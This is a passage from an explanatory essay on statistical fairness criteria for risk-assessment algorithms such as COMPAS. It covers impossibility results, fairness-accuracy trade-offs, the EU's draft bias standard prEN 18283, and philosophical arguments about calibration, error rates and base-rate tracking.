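The equation holds for any program, judge or coin toss that makes at least one correct flag. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, only the first factor in the equation differs between them, so their false positive rates have to differ.

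Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants each. In the higher-risk group 50 will miss court, and in the lower-risk group 20 will. A program has a PPV and a TPR of 80% in both groups.

| | Higher-risk group | Lower-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Will miss court | 50 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 16 |
| False alarms | 10 | 4 |
| Will appear | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 10 / 50 = 20% | 4 / 80 = 5% |

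In both groups, one flag in five is wrong. But the higher-risk group has more flags, so it has more wrong ones, and it has fewer people who would come to court. Someone who would come to court is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in that group as in the other.

The court can equalise any two of the three rates, but then the third has to differ.

| What the court equalises | PPV (higher-risk, lower-risk) | TPR | FPR |
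|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and TPR | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 5% |
| PPV and FPR | 80%, 80% | 20%, 80% | 5%, 5% |
| TPR and FPR | 80%, 50% | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% |

The court could get the second row by randomly ignoring three out of every four flags in the higher-risk group. It would then fail to flag 40 people who will miss court, up from 10. It could get the third row by flagging another 12 people in the lower-risk group who will appear in court. Both changes produce equality by making the program worse for one group.

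### Two proofs from 2016

Two papers explaining the dispute appeared within weeks of each other. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used the identity above to show that when base rates differ, a program with predictive parity can't also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates (100% minus the true positive rate). The exception is a program that never raises a false alarm, because both groups' false positive rates are then zero. If the base rates are equal, all three measures can be equal.

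Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores, which doesn't depend on where a court puts its threshold. (Kleinberg and Mullainathan also worked on the New York bail study.) Their paper, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, asks for three things:

- calibration within groups
- the same average score in both groups for people for whom the outcome occurs
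- the same average score in both groups for people for whom it doesn't

The core of the proof is short. Let *y* be the average score of people for whom the outcome occurs and *x* the average for everyone else. If the scores are calibrated, a group's overall average equals its base rate, so

*p* = (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*, which rearranges to *x*/(1 − *y*) = *p*/(1 − *p*).

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the left side is the same, so the base rates must be the same too. The only exception is when *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which makes the fraction undefined. Prediction is then perfect, because everyone for whom the outcome occurs scores 100% and everyone else scores 0%.

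Among people who would appear in court, the bail tool gives easterners an average score of 22% and westerners 14%. Among people who would miss court, the averages are 34% and 25%. The proof shows that removing both gaps while keeping the tool calibrated would require perfect prediction.

Different base rates can account for most, but not all, of the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found. For the Black and white defendants in its table combined, COMPAS had a PPV of about 62% and a TPR of about 65%. With those same rates in each group, the identity gives false positive rates of about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, a gap of 16 percentage points. The actual gap was 21 points. The remainder is mainly due to COMPAS flagging 72% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest but only 52% of the white ones. This analysis assumes that recorded arrests accurately measure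 reoffending.

### How close two tests can come

The proofs rule out exact equality, but a court might accept approximate equality. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also showed that scores can nearly satisfy all three of their conditions only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

Under the identity, if the base rates in the worked example were 22% and 20% instead of 50% and 20%, the false positive rates would be 5.6% and 5.0%, and few people would object to the difference. Wu and colleagues propose a test that allows small differences. Their program would minimise a weighted total of errors while keeping the gap between the groups' false negative rates within a small tolerance, such as five percentage points. They argue that this makes acceptable programs easier to find and can make them more accurate. But a five-point tolerance for false positive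 rates would not have settled the COMPAS dispute, where the difference in base rates alone produced a gap about three times that size.

Bargh and colleagues, who work at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, examine demographic parity and equalised odds. The share of a group that a program flags is *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, the gap between the shares flagged is therefore

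(difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR).

This is zero if the base rates are equal, or if TPR equals FPR, which means the program flags people no better than chance. One of their examples is a bank that preselects mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, of whom 2,000 would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, of whom 200 would. If it selects 30% of the repayers and 30% of the non-repayers in each group, it passes both tests, but it could get the same result by selecting 30% of applicants at random.

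The formula also shows that the conflict grows as a program improves. Suppose the base rates are 50% in one group and 20% in the other. A weak program with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 40% flags 45% of the first group and 42% of the second, a difference of three points. A better program with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% flags 50% and 32%, a difference of 18 points. Bargh and colleagues recommend that organisations check how far the base rates differ before they rely on demographic parity.

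### Differences and ratios

"Close" also depends on how one measures a gap. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained several programs on COMPAS data and compared the programs' predictions with later arrests. One can calculate from their counts how false positive rates changed when they imposed a constraint meant to produce equalised odds.

| False positive rate | Black defendants | Everyone else | Difference | Ratio |
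|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the constraint | 26.7% | 10.1% | 16.6 points | 2.6 |
| With the constraint | 7.5% | 2.7% | 4.8 points | 2.8 |

The constraint removed most of the disparity as measured by the difference between the rates, but none of it as measured by their ratio. This is because the second program flags far fewer people of every race, and when both rates shrink in proportion, the difference shrinks but the ratio stays the same. An auditor who allowed a gap of five percentage points would therefore pass the second program, while one who required the rates to be within 25% of each other would fail it.

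A ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. Under the "four-fifths rule" in American employment guidelines from 1978, a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the majority's. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also trained a program to satisfy demographic parity, and it flagged 2.3% of Black defendants and 1.4% of everyone else. The program fails the rule if the auditor compares the shares flagged, since the smaller is 64% of the larger, but passes if the auditor compares the shares not flagged, 97.7% and 98.6%, which have a ratio of 99%.

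Small numbers make this worse. The constrained program in the table raised only 12 false alarms among non-Black defendants, so a few more or fewer would have changed the ratio noticeably. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that audits which compare a single number with a fixed limit often report violations in small groups that are only noise, and miss real disparities in large groups. For example, a program with a true false positive rate of 20% in every group has about a one in five chance of wrongly flagging at least six out of 20 people in a small group, an observed rate of 30% or more. The paper proposes tests that adapt to the size of the group and indicate when it is too small to support a verdict.

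### The case that fairness costs accuracy

If scores are accurate and the objective is to prevent as much crime as possible with a fixed number of jail places, the best policy is to jail the people with the highest scores, regardless of group. Any constraint that changes who goes to jail then replaces a higher-risk person with a lower-risk one.

With the bail tool, the court jails 500 easterners and 200 westerners, and 130 of the people it releases miss court. For demographic parity with the same 700 jail places, it would have to jail 350 from each side, releasing 150 easterners with a 40% risk of missing court and jailing 150 westerners with a 10% risk. On average, missed hearings would rise by 150 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 45, from 130 to 175.

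*Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), by Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and colleagues, makes this argument using ProPublica's Broward County records. It estimates each defendant's chance of a new arrest for a violent crime within two years, then compares policies that each jail 30% of defendants. Jailing the riskiest 30% meant jailing 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. The other policies used different risk thresholds for the two groups to satisfy a test of fairness.

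| Constraint | Estimated rise in violent crime | Low-risk people among those jailed |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Demographic parity among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

"Low-risk" here means people whom the court would have released under the single threshold. The constraints therefore led to more victims of violent crime and to the jailing of people who would otherwise have been released.

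### The case that the cost is overstated

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute this. Their main dataset contains 60,789 COMPAS scores but no record of who was arrested again, so the accuracy they first report seems to measure agreement with COMPAS's own high-risk and low-risk labels. They trained a series of programs, from the most accurate to the most equal. Between the first and last programs, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 52.5% for Black defendants, which they report as a loss of 30.93%, and from 81.9% to 78.2% for everyone else.

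They then compared the predictions with a follow-up dataset that covers 6,216 people and corrects ProPublica's error. Their published counts cover 1,244 of them.

| | Most accurate program | Demographic parity program |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants flagged | 218 of 621 | 14 of 621 |
| Others flagged | 82 of 623 | 9 of 623 |
| People with a new arrest whom it flagged | 210 of 441 | 20 of 441 |
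| False alarms | 90 | 3 |
| Accuracy for Black defendants | 72.6% | 59.4% |
| Accuracy for others | 75.8% | 72.4% |

Accuracy for Black defendants fell by 13 percentage points instead of 24 when measured against new arrests, which is still a large drop. The program reached parity by flagging almost nobody. A court with no program would have judged 57.8% of Black defendants and 71.3% of the others correctly.

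The constraint meant to produce equalised odds had a much smaller effect on accuracy, which fell from 74.6% to 74.2% for Black defendants and from 78.5% to 77.5% for everyone else, but it greatly changed the kind of errors the program made. False alarms fell from 141 to 39, while the number of people with a new arrest whom the program failed to flag rose from 151 to 261. If a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, the constrained program does less harm only when *k* is below 102/110, or about 0.93. Someone who thinks needless detention is sufficiently worse than a missed arrest therefore has reason to prefer the constrained program even if they care nothing about equality.

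The program also didn't achieve equalised odds for new arrests. Among defendants who were arrested again, it flagged 49% of those who were Black and 28% of the others, probably because the researchers equalised the rates using COMPAS's classification as the outcome instead of arrests. The small loss from using the program is therefore weak evidence of how much would be lost under full equality.

### When the label is skewed

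Cofone and Khern-am-nuai mainly argue that arrests are a skewed measure of crime, and this argument doesn't depend on the numbers above. They cite estimates that police are more than twice as likely to arrest a Black person as a white person for an offence, and that Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but only 12.5% of people who use illegal drugs. If arrests overstate crime by Black defendants, a program that becomes worse at predicting arrests may not become worse at predicting crime.

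The city of 4,000 people described earlier shows how this could happen. The program that best predicted arrests flagged everyone in the heavily patrolled areas, although crime in the city depended only on age. Demographic parity between neighbourhoods would require the program to flag 1,000 people in each kind of area, and it would then predict arrests best by flagging the young people in each.

| | Accuracy measured against arrests | Accuracy measured against crimes |
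|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 53% | 50% |
| Demographic parity between neighbourhoods | 52% | 55% |

An auditor with only arrest records would report that enforcing fairness lowered accuracy by one percentage point, when it actually raised it by five. If the extra arrests reflected extra crime, the auditor would see the same one-point loss, but the loss would be real.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a constraint could overcorrect. They claim that it does not reduce public safety if the correction is no larger than the skew in arrests. This condition is sensible, but they have no measure of actual offending, so they cannot check whether any of their programs meets it.

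The demographic parity program probably doesn't. It found only 8 of the 179 non-Black defendants who had a new arrest, compared with 55 before the constraint. A racial skew in arrests could explain why some of the arrests it missed among Black defendants don't matter, but not easily why missing another 47 non-Black defendants would be harmless.

The 2017 estimates have the opposite weakness. They use arrests for violent crime as a measure of violent crime, although the paper acknowledges that arrest data may be biased. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai themselves say that the racial disparity in arrests is worse for drug possession than for some other crimes. An estimate based on violent arrests may therefore be less distorted than one based on all arrests, but nobody can determine the size of the distortion from the data.

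The same question arises in lending. In an earlier study of American mortgage applications from 2019, which the Article summarises, Khern-am-nuai and a co-author imposed a constraint that cut the gap in approval rates between Black applicants and others from 17.4 percentage points to 1.5. The number of Black applicants approved rose from 4,722 to 12,494, and approvals for everyone else rose by 6%. Accuracy fell by about three points overall and by almost 15 points for Black applicants. But the program had learned from banks' past decisions, so "accuracy" meant agreeing with those decisions. If the banks had wrongly turned down Black applicants who would have repaid, approving those applicants lowered measured accuracy but corrected a mistake. The applications don't show who would have repaid, so the true loss of accuracy could be larger or smaller.

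### Improvements that cost nothing

Some improvements in fairness should be possible without reducing accuracy, even accuracy in predicting the measured label. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite work by the computer scientist Emily Black and colleagues on model multiplicity. If some equally accurate programs treat groups more equally than others, a developer can choose one of those. Once a developer has found the fairest of the equally accurate programs, any further gain in fairness requires giving up some measured accuracy.

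A standard program may also exaggerate the disparity in its data. In Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's main dataset, Black people were 2.1 times as likely as others to have a high-risk score. When the researchers trained an ordinary statistical model on that data, the ratio in its predictions was 2.7. Thresholds can have this effect. Suppose 60% of the people with one kind of file are high-risk and 40% of those with another kind are. A program that maximises accuracy will label everyone in the first group high-risk and nobody in the second, so a difference of 20 percentage points becomes one of 100. A constraint that removes only this exaggeration makes the predictions resemble the data more closely.

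Cofone's draft paper *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (2025) argues that fairness, defined as equalised odds or predictive parity, can't be at odds with accuracy, because both definitions require a program to perform equally well for each group. This goes too far, because a program can perform equally well in two groups without performing well in either, as the bank that draws names from a hat does. In the worked example above, too, the court equalised error rates by adding mistakes in the group where it had made fewer.

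If a program already predicts a fixed label as accurately as a fixed set of predictors allows, a binding fairness constraint can't increase its accuracy on that label and will usually reduce it. How much this matters depends on how well the label measures what the court cares about, and on whether the program was making the best use of its data before the constraint was added.

### Who makes the choice in Europe

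Since a developer can't satisfy every test, someone has to pick one. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to examine certain "high-risk" systems for bias but leaves the details to technical standards. *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) presents a study of the word "fairness" in four EU laws, including the AI Act. The study starts from the observation that the word's legal meaning remains unclear.

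The standard that deals with bias is prEN 18283, where "prEN" marks a draft European standard. According to Napolitano, the current draft accepts that a provider, the company that develops a system, can't optimise all bias metrics at once. It asks each provider to take these steps:

1. Identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.
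2. Choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice.
3. Set the tolerated error before testing.
4. Record all of this in a "bias profile" within the system's technical documentation.

Fixing the tolerance in advance prevents a company from running its tests and then setting a tolerance just wide enough to pass. The draft also requires the provider to prove that a system is acceptable. It requires tests of the data and of the system's output, but only recommends testing what happens once people use the system. The risk assessments that New York's judges often ignored show how much the outcomes in use can differ from the system's output.

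The scope of the draft standard gives companies further influence, because what counts as unwanted bias depends partly on how the company and its customer describe the system. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body, says the standard covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification".

Under rules like these, Northpointe could have chosen predictive parity, justified it with the argument about base rates, and recorded that COMPAS passed. An authority that inspected the profile could have rejected the justification, but ProPublica and the defendants could not have read the profile. Napolitano points out that only the provider and the authorities see it, and that people have no right to know in advance which fairness objective a provider has chosen. Most high-risk systems used in employment, credit, education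 and welfare also need no outside audit before they go into use, so the company that chose the metric usually judges whether the system meets it.

The draft is not yet in force. It opened for public comment in October 2026, and DIN lists it as a draft standard dated November 2026. Even the finished standard will be only one way to comply, but once the EU publishes a reference to it in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a system that follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the EU had published such a reference for only one of the Act's standards, which concerns quality management.

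According to the same briefing, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, which was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

The people affected by these choices have limited ways to influence them. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies that write the standards, adopted a temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the final vote if the consultation goes well, with comments held over for the next version. If prEN 18283 takes that route, objections to how it handles fairness may not change the first edition. *Standardised bias?* questions whether such bodies should settle matters of fundamental rights. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa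 Anjinho asked the European Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

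## Which test, if any, captures unfairness

A company that has to justify its choice of fairness metric needs some reason to think the metric tracks fairness. Philosophers disagree about which tests do, and some think none does.

The 2016 proofs make fair prediction impossible only if fairness requires all of the conflicting statistics to be equal, though people often leave out that condition. Green and Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say that treating an incompatibility of statistics as an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". They are right about the logic, but a court still needs to know which failed tests should concern it.

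### Coins in two rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, considers eleven proposed tests and argues that only calibration within groups could be necessary for fairness. His method is to describe a prediction that is obviously fair and see which tests it fails:

1. Everyone receives a weighted coin at random. A label on each coin gives its true chance of landing heads.
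2. Everyone then goes at random to room A or room B. Room A ends up with 12 people whose coins say 75% and eight whose coins say 12.5%. Room B gets ten people with 60% coins and ten with 40% coins.
3. An algorithm reads each label and uses that number as the person's score. It predicts heads for everyone above 50% and tails for everyone below.
4. Everyone flips, and heads come up exactly as often as the labels imply.

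| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People who get heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 69% | 52% |
| Average score of people who get tails | 31% | 48% |

The algorithm fails ten of the eleven tests, including demographic parity and equalised odds. It fails them because room A is full of coins that strongly favour heads or tails, while every coin in room B has close to a 50% chance of heads. Unequal base rates can't be the reason, because half the people in each room get heads.

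Yet the algorithm doesn't seem to treat anyone unfairly for being in room B. It ignores the rooms, and no other algorithm could be expected to predict as well. Hedden concludes that failing the ten tests isn't unfair in itself, though it can be evidence of unfairness.

An obvious objection is that being in a room is not like belonging to a race. Hedden agrees that nobody has been oppressed for being in room B, and that a person's room has no effect on their coin. He replies that a single fair case that fails a test is enough to show that the test isn't necessary for fairness. That works against anyone who thinks the tests apply to all groups, but a critic could hold that they apply only to groups with a history of mistreatment. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises another reply to Hedden, which she wrote with three colleagues. A coin's label describes that coin alone, whereas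 a program predicts what one defendant will do from what similar defendants did. The program's predictions may therefore have to meet tests that coin labels don't.

The algorithm in the coin case was also certain to pass the calibration test, because an algorithm that reports everyone's true chance is calibrated in any group. Hedden acknowledges that the case gives no positive argument for calibration and offers a separate one. If a score of 40% meant a 40% risk for one group and a 20% risk for another, a court that acted on the score would be treating people differently because of their group.

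Hedden doesn't think calibration is enough for fairness, and the imagined bail tool shows why. It gives each of 1,000 easterners and 1,000 westerners a risk score of 10% or 40%. Suppose its developers ignored everything that distinguishes one easterner from another and gave them all the eastern base rate of 25%. The scores would still be calibrated in both groups, but a court that jailed everyone scored above 20% would jail every easterner, including the 500 whose risk is 10%.

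Calibration can also require a program to use group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a 10% coin and everyone in room B a 30% coin. Only an algorithm that considers the room can be calibrated in both. *Designing equitable algorithms* reports that if a program that estimates diabetes risk can't use race or ethnicity, nearly 14% of Asian patients miss a screening expected to benefit them, while about 9% of white patients get one expected to leave them worse off. When calibration conflicts with blindness to group membership, Hedden would be inclined to give up blindness.

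### One score and many groups

Hedden's positive argument assumes that calibrated scores mean the same thing for everyone. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) objects that every real person belongs to many groups. In her example, Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a risk score of 8, which is supposed to mean an 80% risk. The tool is calibrated by race and by age, but not by sex.

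| People who score 8 | Share for whom the outcome occurs |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| White 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White 20-year-old women | 70% |

Emily belongs to all five groups, so calibration by race can't determine what her score means. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person's probability depends on the comparison group, and there is no agreed way to choose it. The same problem arises for a tool calibrated for every group on a list, because the list might leave out the group that matters for Emily. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in all groups, because if a tool makes any mistakes, one can define a group made up of the people it gets wrong.

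Hu adds that the argument would still fail if the problem were solved. If a judge knew the right group for each defendant, she could look up that group's rate and wouldn't need calibration to interpret the score.

A defender could instead claim that calibration is fair to white people or to women as a group. Hu thinks this is "cold comfort" to Emily, whose own score still overstates her risk. Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025). They argue that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem when a program makes predictions about many people at once, but can't solve it for one individual.

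Hu's argument refutes the claim that a calibrated score means the same for everyone, but it does less to undermine calibration as a check. If an auditor finds that a score of 8 means an 80% risk for white defendants and 60% for Black defendants, some scores are wrong, and the developers have a fault to fix. Hu allows that calibration might still be useful for finding such faults. In that role, failing the test is much stronger evidence of unfairness than passing it is of fairness.

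### Average scores that track base rates

Benjamin Eva rejects calibration as a requirement for a different reason. Hu describes his example of an insurer whose tool scores young and old drivers by their credit records. Among drivers scored at 5%, the true risk is 3.75% for the young and 2.5% for the old, so the tool is harsher on the older drivers. Among drivers scored at 10%, it favors the older drivers, and the two errors cancel out. Eva concludes that the tool isn't unfair to older drivers overall.

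He proposes "base rate tracking" instead, which requires the differences between groups' average scores to match the differences in their base rates. The bail tool passes because its average scores of 25% and 16% equal the two groups' base rates. *Reevaluating COMPAS* finds that COMPAS departs significantly from base rate tracking, even though it satisfies predictive parity and a weak form of calibration.

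*An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration. Calibrated scores always average out to the base rate, but uncalibrated scores can too. If the bail tool swapped its scores in the east, giving 40% to the 500 safest people and 10% to the 500 riskiest, the eastern average would still be 25%. The paper also proves that, outside trivial cases, a tool can't satisfy both base rate tracking and equalised odds, so using the weaker test doesn't remove the conflict.

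Hu objects that averaging lets one person's good luck offset another's bad luck. An older driver with good credit does not benefit when older drivers with bad credit are treated leniently.

Eva's test requires unequal risks to produce unequal scores, but the Stanford Encyclopedia objects that fairness sometimes seems to require treating unequal risks alike. Airports screen everyone's bags, even though some passengers are more likely to be carrying something forbidden. Many people would find it unfair to search only those passengers.

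Eva could reply that his test applies to scores, while the airport example is about what officials do. When a search does little harm and a missed bomb could kill people, the best threshold for searching is so low that everyone is above it, however much their scores differ. This explains why airports search everybody, but not why extra searches of high-risk passengers can seem unfair even when they would catch more weapons. The objection therefore still has some force against anyone who thinks people should be treated according to their risk.

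### Who bears the cost of mistakes

Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that unequal false positive rates, the core of ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS, aren't unfair in themselves. He imagines a teacher grading essays from two sections of a course, where each essay deserves an A or a B. In both sections, 80% of the Bs she gives are correct.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
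| Essays that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Essays that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs the teacher gives | 10 | 20 |
| Bs that should have been As | 2 | 4 |
| Share of A essays that get a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, who is in Section 2, wrote an A essay and got a B. He complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. But the teacher applied the same standard to everyone, so she would have given his essay a B in Section 1 too. Filbert can fairly complain about the mistake, but his section didn't cause it.

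Long thinks fairness depends on thresholds. A court should set its threshold by weighing the harm of each kind of error, so the threshold will be the same for two groups if errors harm them equally. If needless detention harms members of one group more, perhaps because they are more likely to lose their jobs, their threshold should be higher. For example, if a false alarm and a miss are equally harmful for most people, their threshold is 50%. For people whom a false alarm harms twice as much, it rises to two-thirds. Calibration matters in this account because a score that exaggerates one group's risk has the same effect as lowering that group's threshold.

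Filbert's section had no influence on his essay, but courts can't ignore that living in the east may influence a defendant's file, for instance if police make more arrests there. An easterner who would come back to court could then get a higher score than she would have if she had lived in the west. The philosopher David Gray Grant describes a related problem he calls "evidentiary unfairness". Disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, so even under a uniform threshold, those who would repay a loan or stay out of trouble struggle to show that they are different from their neighbours.

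Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, takes error rates more seriously than Long does. She argues that predictive parity concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness is mostly about how to treat them. If juries could convict Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not but needed proof beyond reasonable doubt for white defendants, one could describe them as accepting ten wrongful acquittals to avoid one wrongful conviction only when the defendant was white. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate in each group. For COMPAS, ProPublica's figures give a ratio of about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

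Hellman warns that unequal ratios of false positives to false negatives may not be evidence of a double standard. The bail tool's ratio is 2 in the east and 0.29 in the west, although its scores are calibrated and it uses the same threshold for both. More easterners are above the threshold, which raises their false positives and lowers their false negatives. Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason for officials to suspect unfairness and to check whether the data are accurate and whether the tool is compounding an earlier injustice.

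Hellman argues that error ratios add to what officials can learn from base rates because they show how those rates affect people, which makes it more important to get the data right. Her preferred remedy is a more accurate program, and she would let it use race to determine which other facts to count. If unstable housing predicts reoffending among white people but not among Black people, for example, the program could ignore it for Black defendants.

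Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, argue that a decision is fair if the person who makes it is equally concerned about people from different groups, whatever the outcomes. Someone who minds less about jailing easterners needlessly will jail them on weaker evidence, so unequal concern leads to unequal thresholds. This view explains why people resent a double standard even when it does them little damage. It accounts less well for unfairness that results from honest mistakes. The hospital that used predicted cost to choose patients may have cared equally about all of them, but its program still gave less help to Black patients than to equally ill white patients.

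### When the same flag leads to jail or to help

Many of these positions diverge when the consequences of a flag change. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson (2019) argues that courts should respond to risk with support instead of restraint whenever they can. Suppose the county stops jailing people who score 40% and instead gives them free transport and help with housing. The scores, the flags and the later outcomes in the table could stay the same.

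| Test | If a flag leads to jail | If a flag leads to services |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration within groups | Passes | Passes |
| Base rate tracking | Passes | Passes |
| Equal false positive rates | Fails, and easterners suffer | Fails, and easterners benefit |
| Equal error ratios | Fails, which suggests too little concern for easterners | Fails, which suggests too little concern for westerners |
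| Thresholds based on the cost of errors | Depends on how much jail harms each group | Depends on how much the services help each group |

Under the new policy, the 40% of reliable easterners whom the tool wrongly flags have nothing to complain about. The people with a grievance are those who need help and don't get it. They include 50% of the westerners who would miss court, but only 20% of the easterners who would.

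Equal false positive rates are the worst test in this case. The county could lower the eastern rate to the western one by withdrawing flags at random, but it would have to take services away from about 320 easterners, nearly 130 of whom would miss court. Long makes the same point by imagining a cash payment for people at high risk of arrest. Equalizing false positive rates would then make it harder for Black defendants to qualify. Anyone who uses error rates as a test therefore has to specify which errors hurt the person being assessed.

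Calibration gives the same result in both columns, even though the first policy is much more likely to be unjust. Hedden argues that the prediction is fair in both cases and any unfairness lies in the decision. He compares this to a congestion charge that falls heavily on poor drivers. A city could keep the charge and cut poor people's taxes, and a county could likewise keep the scores and change what it does with them. But his argument also means that a county can learn little from calibration about whether to use a tool.

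### Groups that start from behind

Hedden's distinction implies that a prediction can't be faulted for merely reflecting social injustice. Lazar and Stone (2023) disagree in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*. They argue that working less well for a group that society has systematically disadvantaged can be a moral fault in a model, regardless of how people later use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's account of their view adds the condition that developers could improve the model for that group without unreasonably worsening it for others.

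In his handout for a talk on the paper, Lazar places this theory of "predictive justice" between two others. Minimalists want engineers to focus on performance and leave social harms to policymakers, while maximalists want engineers to build just societies instead of just algorithms. Lazar and Stone give engineers a duty beyond accuracy but are wary of letting them redesign society.

Their view answers the coin example well. The bail tool sorts 65% of easterners and 80% of westerners correctly, a gap much like the one between the rooms, but nobody owes the people in room B anything. If officials segregated the east and gave it too few buses, the county has a reason to spend money on better data about easterners that it wouldn't have if the gap were an accident. One may still doubt that a less accurate prediction wrongs anybody if no one acts on it.

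*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) presents a harder case for every theory so far. It compares two systems that direct police to particular places, one that forecasts offences from historical crime records and one that records offences on camera as they happen. Both track crime, affect some groups more than others, and operate in an unjust society. The forecast still seems worse, and the paper argues that existing theories, including predictive justice, can't fully explain why. It proposes asking whether the evidence would still be informative if the injustice had never happened. That would be true of film of a burglary but might not be true of a neighbourhood's crime history.

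This idea could also distinguish the two stories about the east of the county, which no test that uses only scores and outcomes could do. If easterners miss court because of segregation and bad buses, an eastern address would do little to predict missed court dates in a just society, so using it to jail people is suspect. If the east is a beach resort full of tourists, the address would be just as predictive in a just society.

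### Whether race can be separated from its correlates

Every test that compares racial groups assumes we know what to hold constant. Suppose a bank approves 80% of applicants with high incomes and 30% of those with low incomes, whatever their race. If 60% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants have high incomes, the bank approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. The racial gap in approval rates is 20 percentage points overall and zero within each income group.

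Someone who thinks race is separate from income can say the second figure isolates the effect of race. The philosopher Fabian Beigang takes this approach to the conflict between fairness tests. He proposes matching people who are alike in everything except the trait in question, then checking predictive parity and equalised odds within the matched groups.

Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann reject the separation. In their example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia retells, a hiring program learns that people who studied mathematics make good programmers, without having data on anyone's sex. But if society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it, being likely to study mathematics is part of what it is to be a man in that society, so the program is still taking sex into account. By the same reasoning, if low income is part of what it is to be Black in America, comparing Black and white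 applicants with the same income removes part of what the comparison was meant to measure.

Naftali Weinberger replies that researchers can keep the usual causal approach if they study the signals of race or sex. An employer reading a CV sees the applicant's name but not their whole social position. Researchers can change only the name and see whether the employer's decision changes.

Weinberger's method works well for detecting whether someone reacts to race. It can't show whether it is fair to reward mathematics or high income, which is closer to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's concern. An auditor can report results without resolving the dispute by publishing both the 20-point gap and the zero, and explaining which view of race would make each relevant. But she can't call the zero "the effect of race" as though that were undisputed.

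### Judging decisions by their effect on welfare

Some economists would judge decisions by their effects on people's lives instead of comparing error rates. Kasy, who criticised definitions of bias that take profit as their standard, favours this approach. Rambachan, Ludwig and two co-authors developed it in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (2020), showing that an official who builds an algorithm to maximise social welfare should train it to predict as well as possible, using every informative fact, including group membership. The official's concern for equality should affect only the decisions made about people at each level of risk. The computer scientists Nir Rosenfeld and Haifeng Xu argue that greater accuracy doesn't automatically improve social outcomes, and want developers to incorporate social welfare into machine learning itself.

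The approach easily handles both jail and services, because it counts the harm of jail and the benefit of services. But someone has to decide how much weight each person's gains and losses get. Suppose a missed hearing does three times as much harm as an ordinary stay in jail. The county can jail everyone the bail tool scores at 40%, or only the westerners with that score. The first policy jails 700 people and leaves 130 missed hearings, while the second jails 200 and leaves 330. The table gives the total harm of each policy, with one ordinary stay in jail as the unit.

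| How the county counts harm | Jail everyone at 40% | Jail only westerners at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | 1,090 | 1,190 |
| Jail counts 1.5 times as much for easterners | 1,340 | 1,190 |
| Missed hearings in the east also count 1.5 times as much | 1,415 | 1,565 |

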